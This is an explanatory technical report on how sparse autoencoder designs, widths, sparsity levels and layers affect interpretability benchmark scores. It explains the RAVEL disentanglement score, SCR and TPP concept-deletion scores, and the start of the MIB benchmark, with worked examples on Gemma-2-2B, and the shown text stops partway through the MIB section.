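# How sparse autoencoder disentanglement scores vary with layer, width and architecture

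## Sparse autoencoders and the designs being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name, such as "located in Asia" or "written in French", so that someone could find the concept inside the model and change it without disturbing the rest. Disentanglement scores measure whether editing a few dictionary entries changes one property, such as the country the model assigns to a city, without changing related properties, such as the city's language. The scores vary with the SAE's design, size and sparsity level, and with the layer of the language model it is trained on.

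### What an autoencoder reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads these lists and adds its result to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE experiments use, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers. An SAE normally reads activations from only one layer.

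The individual numbers in an activation rarely match individual concepts. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. It can do this if the directions are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys the theory.

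In the simplest case, two concepts share one axis, the first at +1 and the second at −1. If they rarely occur together, keeping only positive values almost always reads the first concept correctly, and keeping only negative values does the same for the second. When both occur, they cancel out and both readings fail. With thousands of concepts, the interference is milder, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present. An SAE is meant to undo this overlap by recovering the separate directions without concept labels.

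### The basic autoencoder and its measures

The original design uses a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For an activation *x* it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder, which produces one number for each entry in the dictionary. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each of those numbers by a direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds everything up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. An entry's number and its direction together make up a latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

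$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which multiplies the total latent activation by λ and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ must have unit length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match, without switching off any latents.

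An SAE's width is its number of latents. The researcher chooses the width, so it should not be read as a count of concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench*, now the standard comparison of designs, at widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 (written 4k, 16k and 65k). Some latents may be dead, meaning that they never fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures.

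L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a low L0 means high sparsity. Most studies use L0 values between about 20 and 200, while the SAEBench suite covers 20 to 1,000.

Two measures describe reconstruction quality. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

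Loss recovered looks at behaviour instead. The experimenter puts the reconstruction in place of the real activation, lets the language model carry on, and records how well it still predicts the next token. If $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

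A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. The scale is generous because setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction can score high by comparison. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2%, yet it degraded GPT-4's predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. SAEBench sets the activation to zero, but some researchers replace it with its average, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

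Good reconstruction at high sparsity is also not the goal in itself, because an SAE can achieve it without explaining anything. For example, an infinitely wide SAE could keep one latent for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1.

### Changing how latents switch on

The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly. If the correct value of a latent on some token is *a*, the value *f* that minimises the training loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$, so the latent is too weak by the same amount every time it fires. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to using the same encoder to decide which latents fire and to estimate how strongly. Their gated SAE uses a separate path for each and applies the penalty only to the path that decides which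 latents fire. They found that it needed about half as many active latents as the ReLU design for similar reconstruction.

The JumpReLU SAE reaches a similar separation with a smaller change. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold θ. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through untouched:

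$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

where *H* is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Suppose a latent's input hovers around 0.4 when its concept is absent and reaches 0.8 when it is present. An ordinary ReLU fires in both cases. Lowering its bias by 0.5 silences the false alarm but also cuts the true reading to 0.3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 and 0.8. The penalty changes too, from the sum of the activations to the number of active latents, which is L0 itself. A count moves in jumps and has no slope for training to follow, so the method estimates one from the inputs that fall close to the threshold.

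Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly. With a penalty, the researcher has to try several values of λ to reach a target L0. Setting L0 directly makes it easier to compare designs, since two SAEs with different L0 are hard to compare fairly.

The drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of active latents, $k$, whether the token is a comma or a rare surname. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number can vary by token. In their experiments, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens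 in its batch.

P-annealing keeps the ReLU architecture and changes only the training penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the penalty $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and an activation of 0.1 is penalized a tenth as much as an activation of 1. At *p* = 0.2 it is penalized 63% as much, so the penalty is close to a fixed amount per active latent. Training starts at *p* = 1 because, in early trials, starting with a low *p* tended to leave it stuck in poor solutions.

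### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

All five designs aim to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. However, a toy example shows how sparsity itself can distort the dictionary.

Suppose the directions for "Asia" and "India" are orthogonal unit vectors. India is in Asia, so every token about India contains both directions. Let 5% of tokens be about India and another 20% about Asia but not India. The dictionary we want has one latent for Asia and one for India. Tokens about India use both latents, so the average L1 penalty, without the factor λ, is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30.

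A second dictionary has a lower penalty. Its India latent adds the Asia direction as well as its own, and its Asia latent stays silent when the token is about India. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty drops to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25. (If the India latent's direction must have length one, the penalty is 0.27, which is still below 0.30.) Shi and colleagues show that when a share δ of the Asia direction has moved into the India latent, the penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the rate of India tokens and $p_{10}$ the rate of other Asian ones. Each small increase in δ lowers the penalty, so training has a downhill slope all the way from the first dictionary to the second.

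This is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption* and confirmed that training produces it. They built artificial data from four concepts, one present 25% of the time and three present 5% of the time. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer concepts could occur only together with the common one, which gives the same rates as the Asia example, the common concept's latent stopped firing on the shared cases.

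They found the same thing in every SAE they tested on real language models. One SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has a latent that looks like a clean detector for words beginning with S, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead and supplies the missing "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, deleting that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Looking only at the words that activate the S latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

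Feature splitting goes further, replacing a general latent with several narrower ones. If the toy dictionary has enough latents for every Asian country to have its own, each including the Asia direction, the general latent becomes redundant and the concept "Asia" is spread over dozens of narrower latents. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found "starts with L" divided between one latent for capital L and one for small l. They consider this kind of split fairly harmless, because both parts are easy to find. A split need not reflect anything in the model, though. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Sparsity can also fuse unrelated concepts, since using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using one for "red"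 and another for "triangle".

These distortions directly interfere with editing the model. If the India latent also carries "Asia", switching it off to change a city's country also disturbs the information about its continent. Editing the Asia latent has no effect on Indian cities, because that latent doesn't activate on them.

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is an attempt to remove the incentive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the BatchTopK rule but order the dictionary and require several prefixes of it to reconstruct the activation alone. In their main experiment the prefixes are the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, followed by the full 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of all of them:

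$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents, and the last term is a small extra loss, taken from TopK, that keeps latents from dying.

Suppose the first prefix in the toy example has room for the Asia latent but not the India latent. On a token about India, the prefix has a squared error of 1 if the Asia latent fires, since only the India direction is missing, and 2 if it does not. Failing to fire now increases the error, and the India latent cannot compensate because it is outside the first prefix. Latents early in the dictionary should therefore represent general concepts and fire on every case of them, while later latents add detail.

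Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption on real activations. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for a plain BatchTopK SAE. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained, against 72% for BatchTopK. First letters are easy to check but may not be typical of other concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

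A low absorption rate means that a general latent fires where it should. The RAVEL score and related tests instead measure whether changing that latent changes one property of a city and leaves the others intact. This report examines which of the choices available to someone training an SAE, namely the design, L0, width and layer, make a concept separately editable.

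## How RAVEL scores the isolation of one attribute

In RAVEL, a good edit makes the language model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced the test in *RAVEL* (2024) to compare several ways of finding concepts in activations, including SAEs. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". SAEBench includes a modified version, and researchers still use RAVEL to judge new designs, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues did in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

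The original dataset covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, and the value of "country" for Paris is France. Some attributes overlap more than others. A city's country determines its continent, while its time zone only narrows down the country. Knowing its latitude helps little in predicting its longitude, although both are numbers of the same kind. The city set has 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates, which are sentences with a gap for the city's name.

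### One edit, step by step

Suppose the experimenter wants to give Paris the country of Tokyo. Paris is then the base and Tokyo the source. The edit needs a mask, a list that marks which latents to copy. Given a mask for "country", the test runs as follows:

1. Run the language model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the chosen layer on the last token of the city's name.
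2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and record the activation at the same layer on the last token of "Paris".
3. Encode both activations with the SAE, which gives two lists of latent values.
4. In the Paris list, replace the values of the marked latents with Tokyo's values and leave all others alone.
5. Decode the mixed list, put the result where the Paris activation was, and let the remaining layers run.
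6. Read the model's answer. The edit has worked if the answer is "Japan".
7. Make the same edit on a prompt about another attribute, such as "People in Paris speak". Here the answer should still be "French".

In symbols, let $x$ be the Paris activation, $x'$ the Tokyo activation, and $s_i$ the mask's entry for latent $i$, which is 1 for a marked latent and 0 otherwise. The mixed latents and the new activation are

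$$\tilde f_i = (1 - s_i)\,f_i(x) + s_i\,f_i(x'), \qquad \tilde x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\tilde f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Researchers call this kind of edit an interchange intervention. Its advantage over adjusting a latent by hand is that every copied value is one the latent takes on some input. An arbitrary value could put the model in a state that no text would produce, and its answers there would be poor evidence of how it normally works.

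When a name has several tokens, as "Rio de Janeiro" does, the edit changes only the last one. Earlier work suggests that language models gather information about an entity at its last token. Huang and colleagues call editing only this token a simplification, because the other tokens may also carry part of the information. An edit can therefore fail even if the SAE has separated the concepts well, because later layers still get information about the old city from an unedited token.

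### Cause, isolation and their average

The answers to the two kinds of prompt give two sub-scores. Cause is the share of edits after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. Isolation is the share of answers about other attributes that keep the base's value. For a target attribute $A$ in a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\text{answer on } A = A_{\text{source}}\big]$$

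$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\text{answer on } B = B_{\text{base}}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

"The RAVEL score" usually means the disentangle score. In the original benchmark, the score for cities is the average over all the city attributes, and the overall score is the average over the entity types.

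*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports all three scores for an SAE with 65k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE is from Gemma Scope, a public collection released by Google DeepMind. Its cause score was 0.676, its isolation score was 0.736, and its disentangle score was 0.706, the mean of the other two.

The appendix to that paper instead defines "disentangle" as leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" as the combination of cause and disentangle. The paper's own numbers rule this out. If isolation were the average of cause and disentangle, it would be 0.691 for this SAE, not 0.736. The figures for a 16k SAE on the same layer (cause 0.655, isolation 0.736, disentangle 0.696) also fit the original definition.

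Edits with the same average score can behave very differently. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a smaller version of the test with 40 cities and two attributes, country and continent. With OpenAI's SAE on layer 1, edits aimed at the country changed it 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51% of the time. Edits aimed at the continent changed it 49% of the time and preserved the country 97% of the time. Both pairs average 0.73, but the country edits often changed the continent too, while about half of the continent edits failed to change the continent.

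RAVEL's definition of isolation is also debatable when one attribute depends on another. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that works out the continent from the country should change both answers. RAVEL counts that as a failure because it requires the continent to stay "Europe". A low isolation score can therefore mean that the SAE mixes two concepts or that the language model derives one fact from the other. Huang and colleagues accept this, and point out that full separation may be impossible for some pairs of attributes and that finding such a pair is informative about the model.

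### Choosing the latents with a probe or with a trained mask

An SAE's latents are unlabeled, so evaluators have to identify which of the thousands correspond to the attribute "country". The original benchmark and SAEBench do this differently.

For each attribute, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the latent values. They used an L1 penalty, which drives most of the probe's weights to zero, and selected the latents whose weight exceeded a small cut-off. They varied the penalty to get larger and smaller sets of latents.

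A probe finds latents that predict the country, but the language model may not use those latents to produce its answer. The probe may also select latents that affect other attributes, because nothing in its training discourages this. For example, a latent for "French-speaking" helps to predict "France", but copying its value from Tokyo would disturb the answer about language.

Results for the SAE trained on Llama2-7B, a larger open model from Meta, varied by attribute. On cities not used during selection, edits to the country scored 0.70 on cause but only 0.40 on isolation. Edits to the language scored 0.05 on cause and 0.92 on isolation, so they had little effect. Across all six city attributes, cause averaged 0.24 and isolation 0.82, for a disentangle score of 0.53.

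SAEBench instead learns the mask from the edits themselves, following Chaudhary and Geiger. Each entry has to be 0 or 1, which leaves training without a slope, as with JumpReLU's count of active latents, so the method starts with a soft mask. Each latent gets a trainable number $a_i$, and

$$s_i = \sigma(a_i / T)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $T$ is a temperature that falls during training. Take a latent with $a_i = 0.5$. At $T = 1$ its entry is 0.62, so the edit blends 62% of Tokyo's value with 38% of Paris's. At $T = 0.1$ the entry is 0.993, and at SAEBench's final temperature of 0.0001 it is 1 for all practical purposes. A latent with $a_i = -0.5$ goes to 0 in the same way.

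The training loss covers both halves of the score. On some examples the model should give the source's value for the target attribute, and on others it should keep the base's value for a different attribute. The experimenter adjusts the $a_i$ to raise the probability the model gives to the right answer in each case, while the language model and the SAE stay fixed. Huang and colleagues had already used this two-sided loss, but to select raw activation values rather than SAE latents.

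In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use two of RAVEL's five entity types, cities and Nobel laureates. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for laureates. They keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the language model answers most accurately. They train each mask for two passes over 7,000 examples, half about cause and half about isolation, and compute the scores on a separate set of 3,000 examples.

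This selection makes sense because nobody can test an edit to a fact the model never knew, but it means the scores apply to well-known entities and prompts that suit the model. The scores also come almost entirely from one language model, Gemma-2-2B. According to Chanin, SAEBench's code has no RAVEL datasets for other models.

Training a mask means running the language model thousands of times, so RAVEL is the slowest test in the suite, at about 45 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card. The score also depends slightly on how the mask is trained. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because a different batch size can produce a slightly different mask.

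### What a score of 0.7 means

An edit that does nothing can score about 0.5, so a score of 0.706 does not mean that the edits work about 70% of the time. If an SAE reconstructs perfectly and the mask marks no latents, the edit leaves the activation unchanged. The model still outputs "France", so cause is near 0, and it still outputs "French", so isolation is near 1. The average is about 0.5.

This approximate value comes from the definitions, not from a measurement. The Cause score would be slightly above 0 if some pairs of entities share a value, as Paris and Lyon do for country, because an unchanged answer would then count as a success. The Isolation score would be slightly below 1 because the model makes some mistakes even on facts it usually gets right. After a similar selection of entities and prompts, Llama2-7B answered 97% of the city questions correctly.

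Copying everything gives about the same result in the ideal case. If all of Tokyo's information replaced that of Paris, and the two cities differed on every attribute, cause would be 1 and isolation 0, for an average of 0.5. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the whole activation, the score was only 0.405. Since isolation cannot be negative, cause was at most 0.81, so even replacing everything at one token did not always make the model give the new answer.

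Rearranging the formula makes the scale easier to read. If $d = 1 - \mathrm{Iso}$ is the rate at which other answers go wrong, then

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} - d)$$

The score exceeds 0.5 only if the edit changes the target answer more often than it makes the other answers wrong. For the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, the edit changed the target answer in 67.6% of cases and made the other answers wrong in 26.4%. Adding half the difference (0.206) to 0.5 gives a score of 0.706.

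For the top of the scale, Karvonen and colleagues trained directions specifically for this task, using a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS rotates the activation space and learns which of the new axes to swap. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the learned directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the edit is

$$\tilde x = (I - W^{\top} W)\,x + W^{\top} W\,x'$$

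The intervention replaces the part of the Paris activation along those directions with Tokyo's and leaves the rest unchanged. Multitask DAS (MDAS) also trains on the isolation examples. SAEBench trains the rotation and a mask together for ten passes over the data and reaches a disentangle score of 0.87.

| Case | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy nothing, perfect reconstruction (derived) | about 0 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
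| Copy everything, ideal case (derived) | about 1 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
| Gemma Scope SAE, 65k latents, layer 12 | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| Trained directions in SAEBench | not given | not given | 0.87 |

On this scale, 0.706 is 56% of the way from doing nothing (0.5) to the trained directions (0.87), since (0.706 − 0.5) / (0.87 − 0.5) ≈ 0.56. This figure is also derived, and it treats 0.5 as the exact starting point. A difference of 0.04 between SAEs is about a tenth of the usable range, so small gaps matter more than they seem to.

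The 0.87 is a practical ceiling that longer training or another method might exceed. It also applies to only one language model and one set of attributes. On new entities in Llama2-7B, MDAS reached 0.73 for the six city attributes and 0.60 over all five entity types. In GPT-2 small, with only country and continent to separate, Chaudhary and Geiger's trained directions reached 0.94 to 0.96 on layer 1. Raw scores from different versions of the test are not comparable, because a score of 0.70 would be excellent in one of these settings and mediocre in another.

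The score of 0.87 may fall short of 1 partly because some of the attributes are hard to separate. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language with any of their five supervised methods, though they could separate language from continent. SAEBench tests all three attributes.

### Why poor reconstruction can lower the score

Step 5 of the test replaces the whole activation with the SAE's output, so any error in the reconstruction goes into the language model along with the edit. The experimenter could avoid this. If $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ is the part of the Paris activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, adding it back gives

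$$\tilde x + \varepsilon = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(s \odot (f(x') - f(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The original activation then stays intact except for the copied latents, and an empty mask changes nothing at all. SAEBench does this in some of its other tests.

For RAVEL, however, Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back lowered the cause score and often reduced the disentangle score by about 0.02, so they leave it out. They do not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that the error contains some of the model's information about Paris, including its country, which would counteract the edit.

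The drawback of this choice is that an SAE with poor reconstruction can damage the answers even before any latent is copied. Huang and colleagues had already warned that larger reconstruction errors make SAE edits less informative about the original model. DAS does not have this problem because a rotation loses no information. The gap between an SAE and the trained ceiling therefore reflects both how poorly the SAE's latents separate the attributes and how much information the SAE has lost.

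Chaudhary and Geiger measured the loss from reconstruction alone by asking GPT-2 small about cities without copying any latents. On layer 1, OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the correct answers in the country test. A widely used SAE by Joseph Bloom preserved only 56%, and its disentangle score was 0.43, below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score.

Copying the Bloom SAE's latents still improved the score considerably, but from a much lower starting point. With 56% of the answers intact, an empty mask would score roughly 0.28, since cause would be about 0 and isolation about 0.56. The SAE's low score therefore does not show that its latents made separating the two attributes worse. Losing answers in this way can also leave deliberately broken or random SAEs with scores near 0.29 in Chanin's tests.

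The two measurements do not always agree. For one SAE from Apollo Research, reconstruction alone preserved 1% of the answers, but edits through the same SAE scored 0.59. These figures are hard to reconcile, and Chaudhary and Geiger do not discuss them.

They did, however, run an empty edit for every SAE and plot the result next to that SAE's score. This is a better baseline than an assumed 0.5, because the empty edit passes through the same imperfect reconstruction as the real one. Subtracting the empty edit's result from the score would separate the effect of editing the latents from the damage caused by reconstruction.

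### What a high score leaves open

An SAE can score high on RAVEL without having one latent, or even a handful, for "country". SAEBench lists no limit on mask size among its settings. The isolation examples discourage copying everything, and Huang and colleagues found that a two-sided loss kept their masks small without a separate penalty on size. But a mask can still select a large share of the active latents.

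Chaudhary and Geiger found that about 97.7% of the latents in OpenAI's layer 1 SAE were inactive on the city token. The country mask copied 1.5% of all latents and left another 0.6% active but untouched, so it replaced roughly 70% of the active ones. This edit swaps most of what the SAE encodes about the city, which is far from the hope that a person could find the latent for a concept and change it alone.

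Supervision is also an open issue, because the SAE learns its dictionary without labels but the mask is trained on thousands of labelled edits to select latents. A researcher looking for "country" by reading the texts that activate each latent would not have that help. The score measures how well a trained search can assemble an edit from the dictionary, which is a more generous test than whether the right latents are easy to recognise.

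Such a search can do reasonably well even without an SAE. When Chaudhary and Geiger trained the same kind of mask on GPT-2 small's raw activations, it scored 0.71 for country and 0.72 for continent on layer 1. OpenAI's SAE scored 0.73 on both, and the other three SAEs scored lower than the raw activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt by reporting that SAEs whose components stay frozen during training score about as well as fully trained ones.

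A mask can also succeed with too few latents. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few influential latents may be enough to alter the model's answer even when the concept is spread over many others. If ten latents encode "France" and copying three of them changes the answer to "Japan", the cause score is perfect although the other seven still encode "France". To find out whether a small set of latents contains the whole concept, an experimenter has to delete that set and check whether any trace of the concept remains.

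## Scores from deleting concepts and from locating causal variables

Two of SAEBench's scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), delete a few latents by setting them to zero, then check which concepts simple classifiers can still read from the activation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) swaps latents, as RAVEL does, but extends the method from facts about cities to the intermediate steps of a calculation.

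### SCR: removing a misleading cue

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a spurious correlation. Suppose a researcher wants to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear probe trained on the language model's activations for these texts will pick up gender as well as profession, so it will make mistakes on a balanced test set that also contains female professors and male nurses. A probe that relied on gender alone would get half of that set right. If the SAE has separate latents for gender, deleting them should make the probe rely on profession alone and raise its accuracy.

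The idea comes from a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks at the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task. SCR replaces the person with another probe, trained to predict gender. Each latent gets an attribution score

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $p$ is the gender probe's weights, and $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's average activations on biographies of women and of men. The first factor is the amount by which one unit of the latent moves the probe's reading. If it is 0.5 and the latent averages 2.0 for women and 0.2 for men, the attribution is 0.9. If a latent averages 1.0 for both groups, its attribution is 0 however strongly its direction matches the probe, because it does not help to tell the groups apart. The experimenter ranks the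 latents by the absolute size of $I_i$, so that latents for either gender qualify, and deletes the top *N*.

In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also filtered the selected latents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which concepts each one related to. SCR scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the filter to save money and avoid the language model's biases.

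The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the deletion wins back:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the probe trained without the bias reaches 95%, the score is (75 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.43. If the deleted latents also carry information about the profession, accuracy may fall instead, and a drop from 60% to 55% would give a score of −0.14.

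SAEBench runs the test on four pairs of professions from the biography dataset Bias in Bios: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books versus CDs and vinyl. For the reviews, the misleading cue is whether the review is positive or negative.

The deletion budget *N*, which is set to 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500, has a large effect on the score. For the 65k Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin reports 0.114 with 5 deletions, 0.263 with 20 and 0.364 with 100. For the 16k SAE on the same layer, the score rises to 0.410 with 50 deletions and then falls to 0.302 with 500, plausibly because latents further down the ranking carry more information about profession than about gender. SCR scores are therefore comparable only at the same budget. SAEBench's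 main results use 20, which is few enough latents to inspect by hand, while Chanin treats 10 as standard.

### TPP: damaging one class and sparing the others

SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide, which limits the concepts it can cover, but TPP works with any collection of texts sorted into classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. Each class has its own probe to separate its texts from a random mix of the others.

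The experimenter ranks latents by their attribution to one class's probe, deletes the top *N* and measures the accuracy of all five probes. This time the sign of the attribution matters, because only latents that speak for the class should go. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion of latents chosen for class *i*. Then

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

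Suppose deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy from 95% to 70%, a drop of 25 points. The accountant probe loses 4 points, the architect probe 3, the dentist probe 1 and the filmmaker probe none, an average of 2. The result for attorneys is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, and the TPP score is the average of these results over all classes. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order, $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would give −0.23 here, although Karvonen and colleagues treat high scores as good.

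TPP cannot get close to 1. If half the test texts are about attorneys, a probe that has lost all its information still gets about 50% right, so a probe that starts at 95% can lose only about 45 points. TPP is also very small when few deletions are allowed. For the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, it is 0.025 with 10 deletions and 0.345 with 500. Unlike SCR's formula, TPP's does not divide by the possible improvement. On the SAEBench project page, Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across language models, because the probes may start from very different accuracies.

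### What a deletion leaves behind

For SCR and TPP, SAEBench normally adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, which it does not do for RAVEL. Deleting a set $L$ of latents then subtracts their contributions from the original activation and changes nothing else:

$$\tilde x = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Deleting no latents therefore scores exactly 0 on both tests, whereas RAVEL's scale starts at about 0.5. Poor reconstruction also does not damage the probes' input. However, deleting latents cannot remove information that the SAE failed to capture. If part of the gender signal is in the reconstruction error, the biased probe can still use it no matter how many latents the experimenter removes.

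Both tests also measure the effect on probes, not on the language model's output. A probe may rely on information that the model never uses. SCR also does not retrain its probe after the deletion, so a high score shows only that this probe has mostly stopped relying on gender. A new probe might still find gender in the edited activations. Using probes makes the tests faster, because the experimenter can compute the activations once and reuse them. SCR takes about 6 minutes per SAE and TPP about 2, far less than RAVEL.

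### MIB: swapping one step of a calculation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAEs with other methods for finding a variable inside a language model. Its causal-localization score, called interchange intervention accuracy, requires a guess about how the language model reaches its answer, written as a causal model (a small program with named variables).

For two-digit addition, the causal model is the usual school method: add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the sum is 10 or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. The researcher also needs a featurizer, a function that turns an activation into a list of features and back. This can be an SAE, a rotation like the one in DAS, or no change, which leaves the activation's raw numbers as the features. Finally, the researcher picks the features thought to hold the variable of interest, here the carry.

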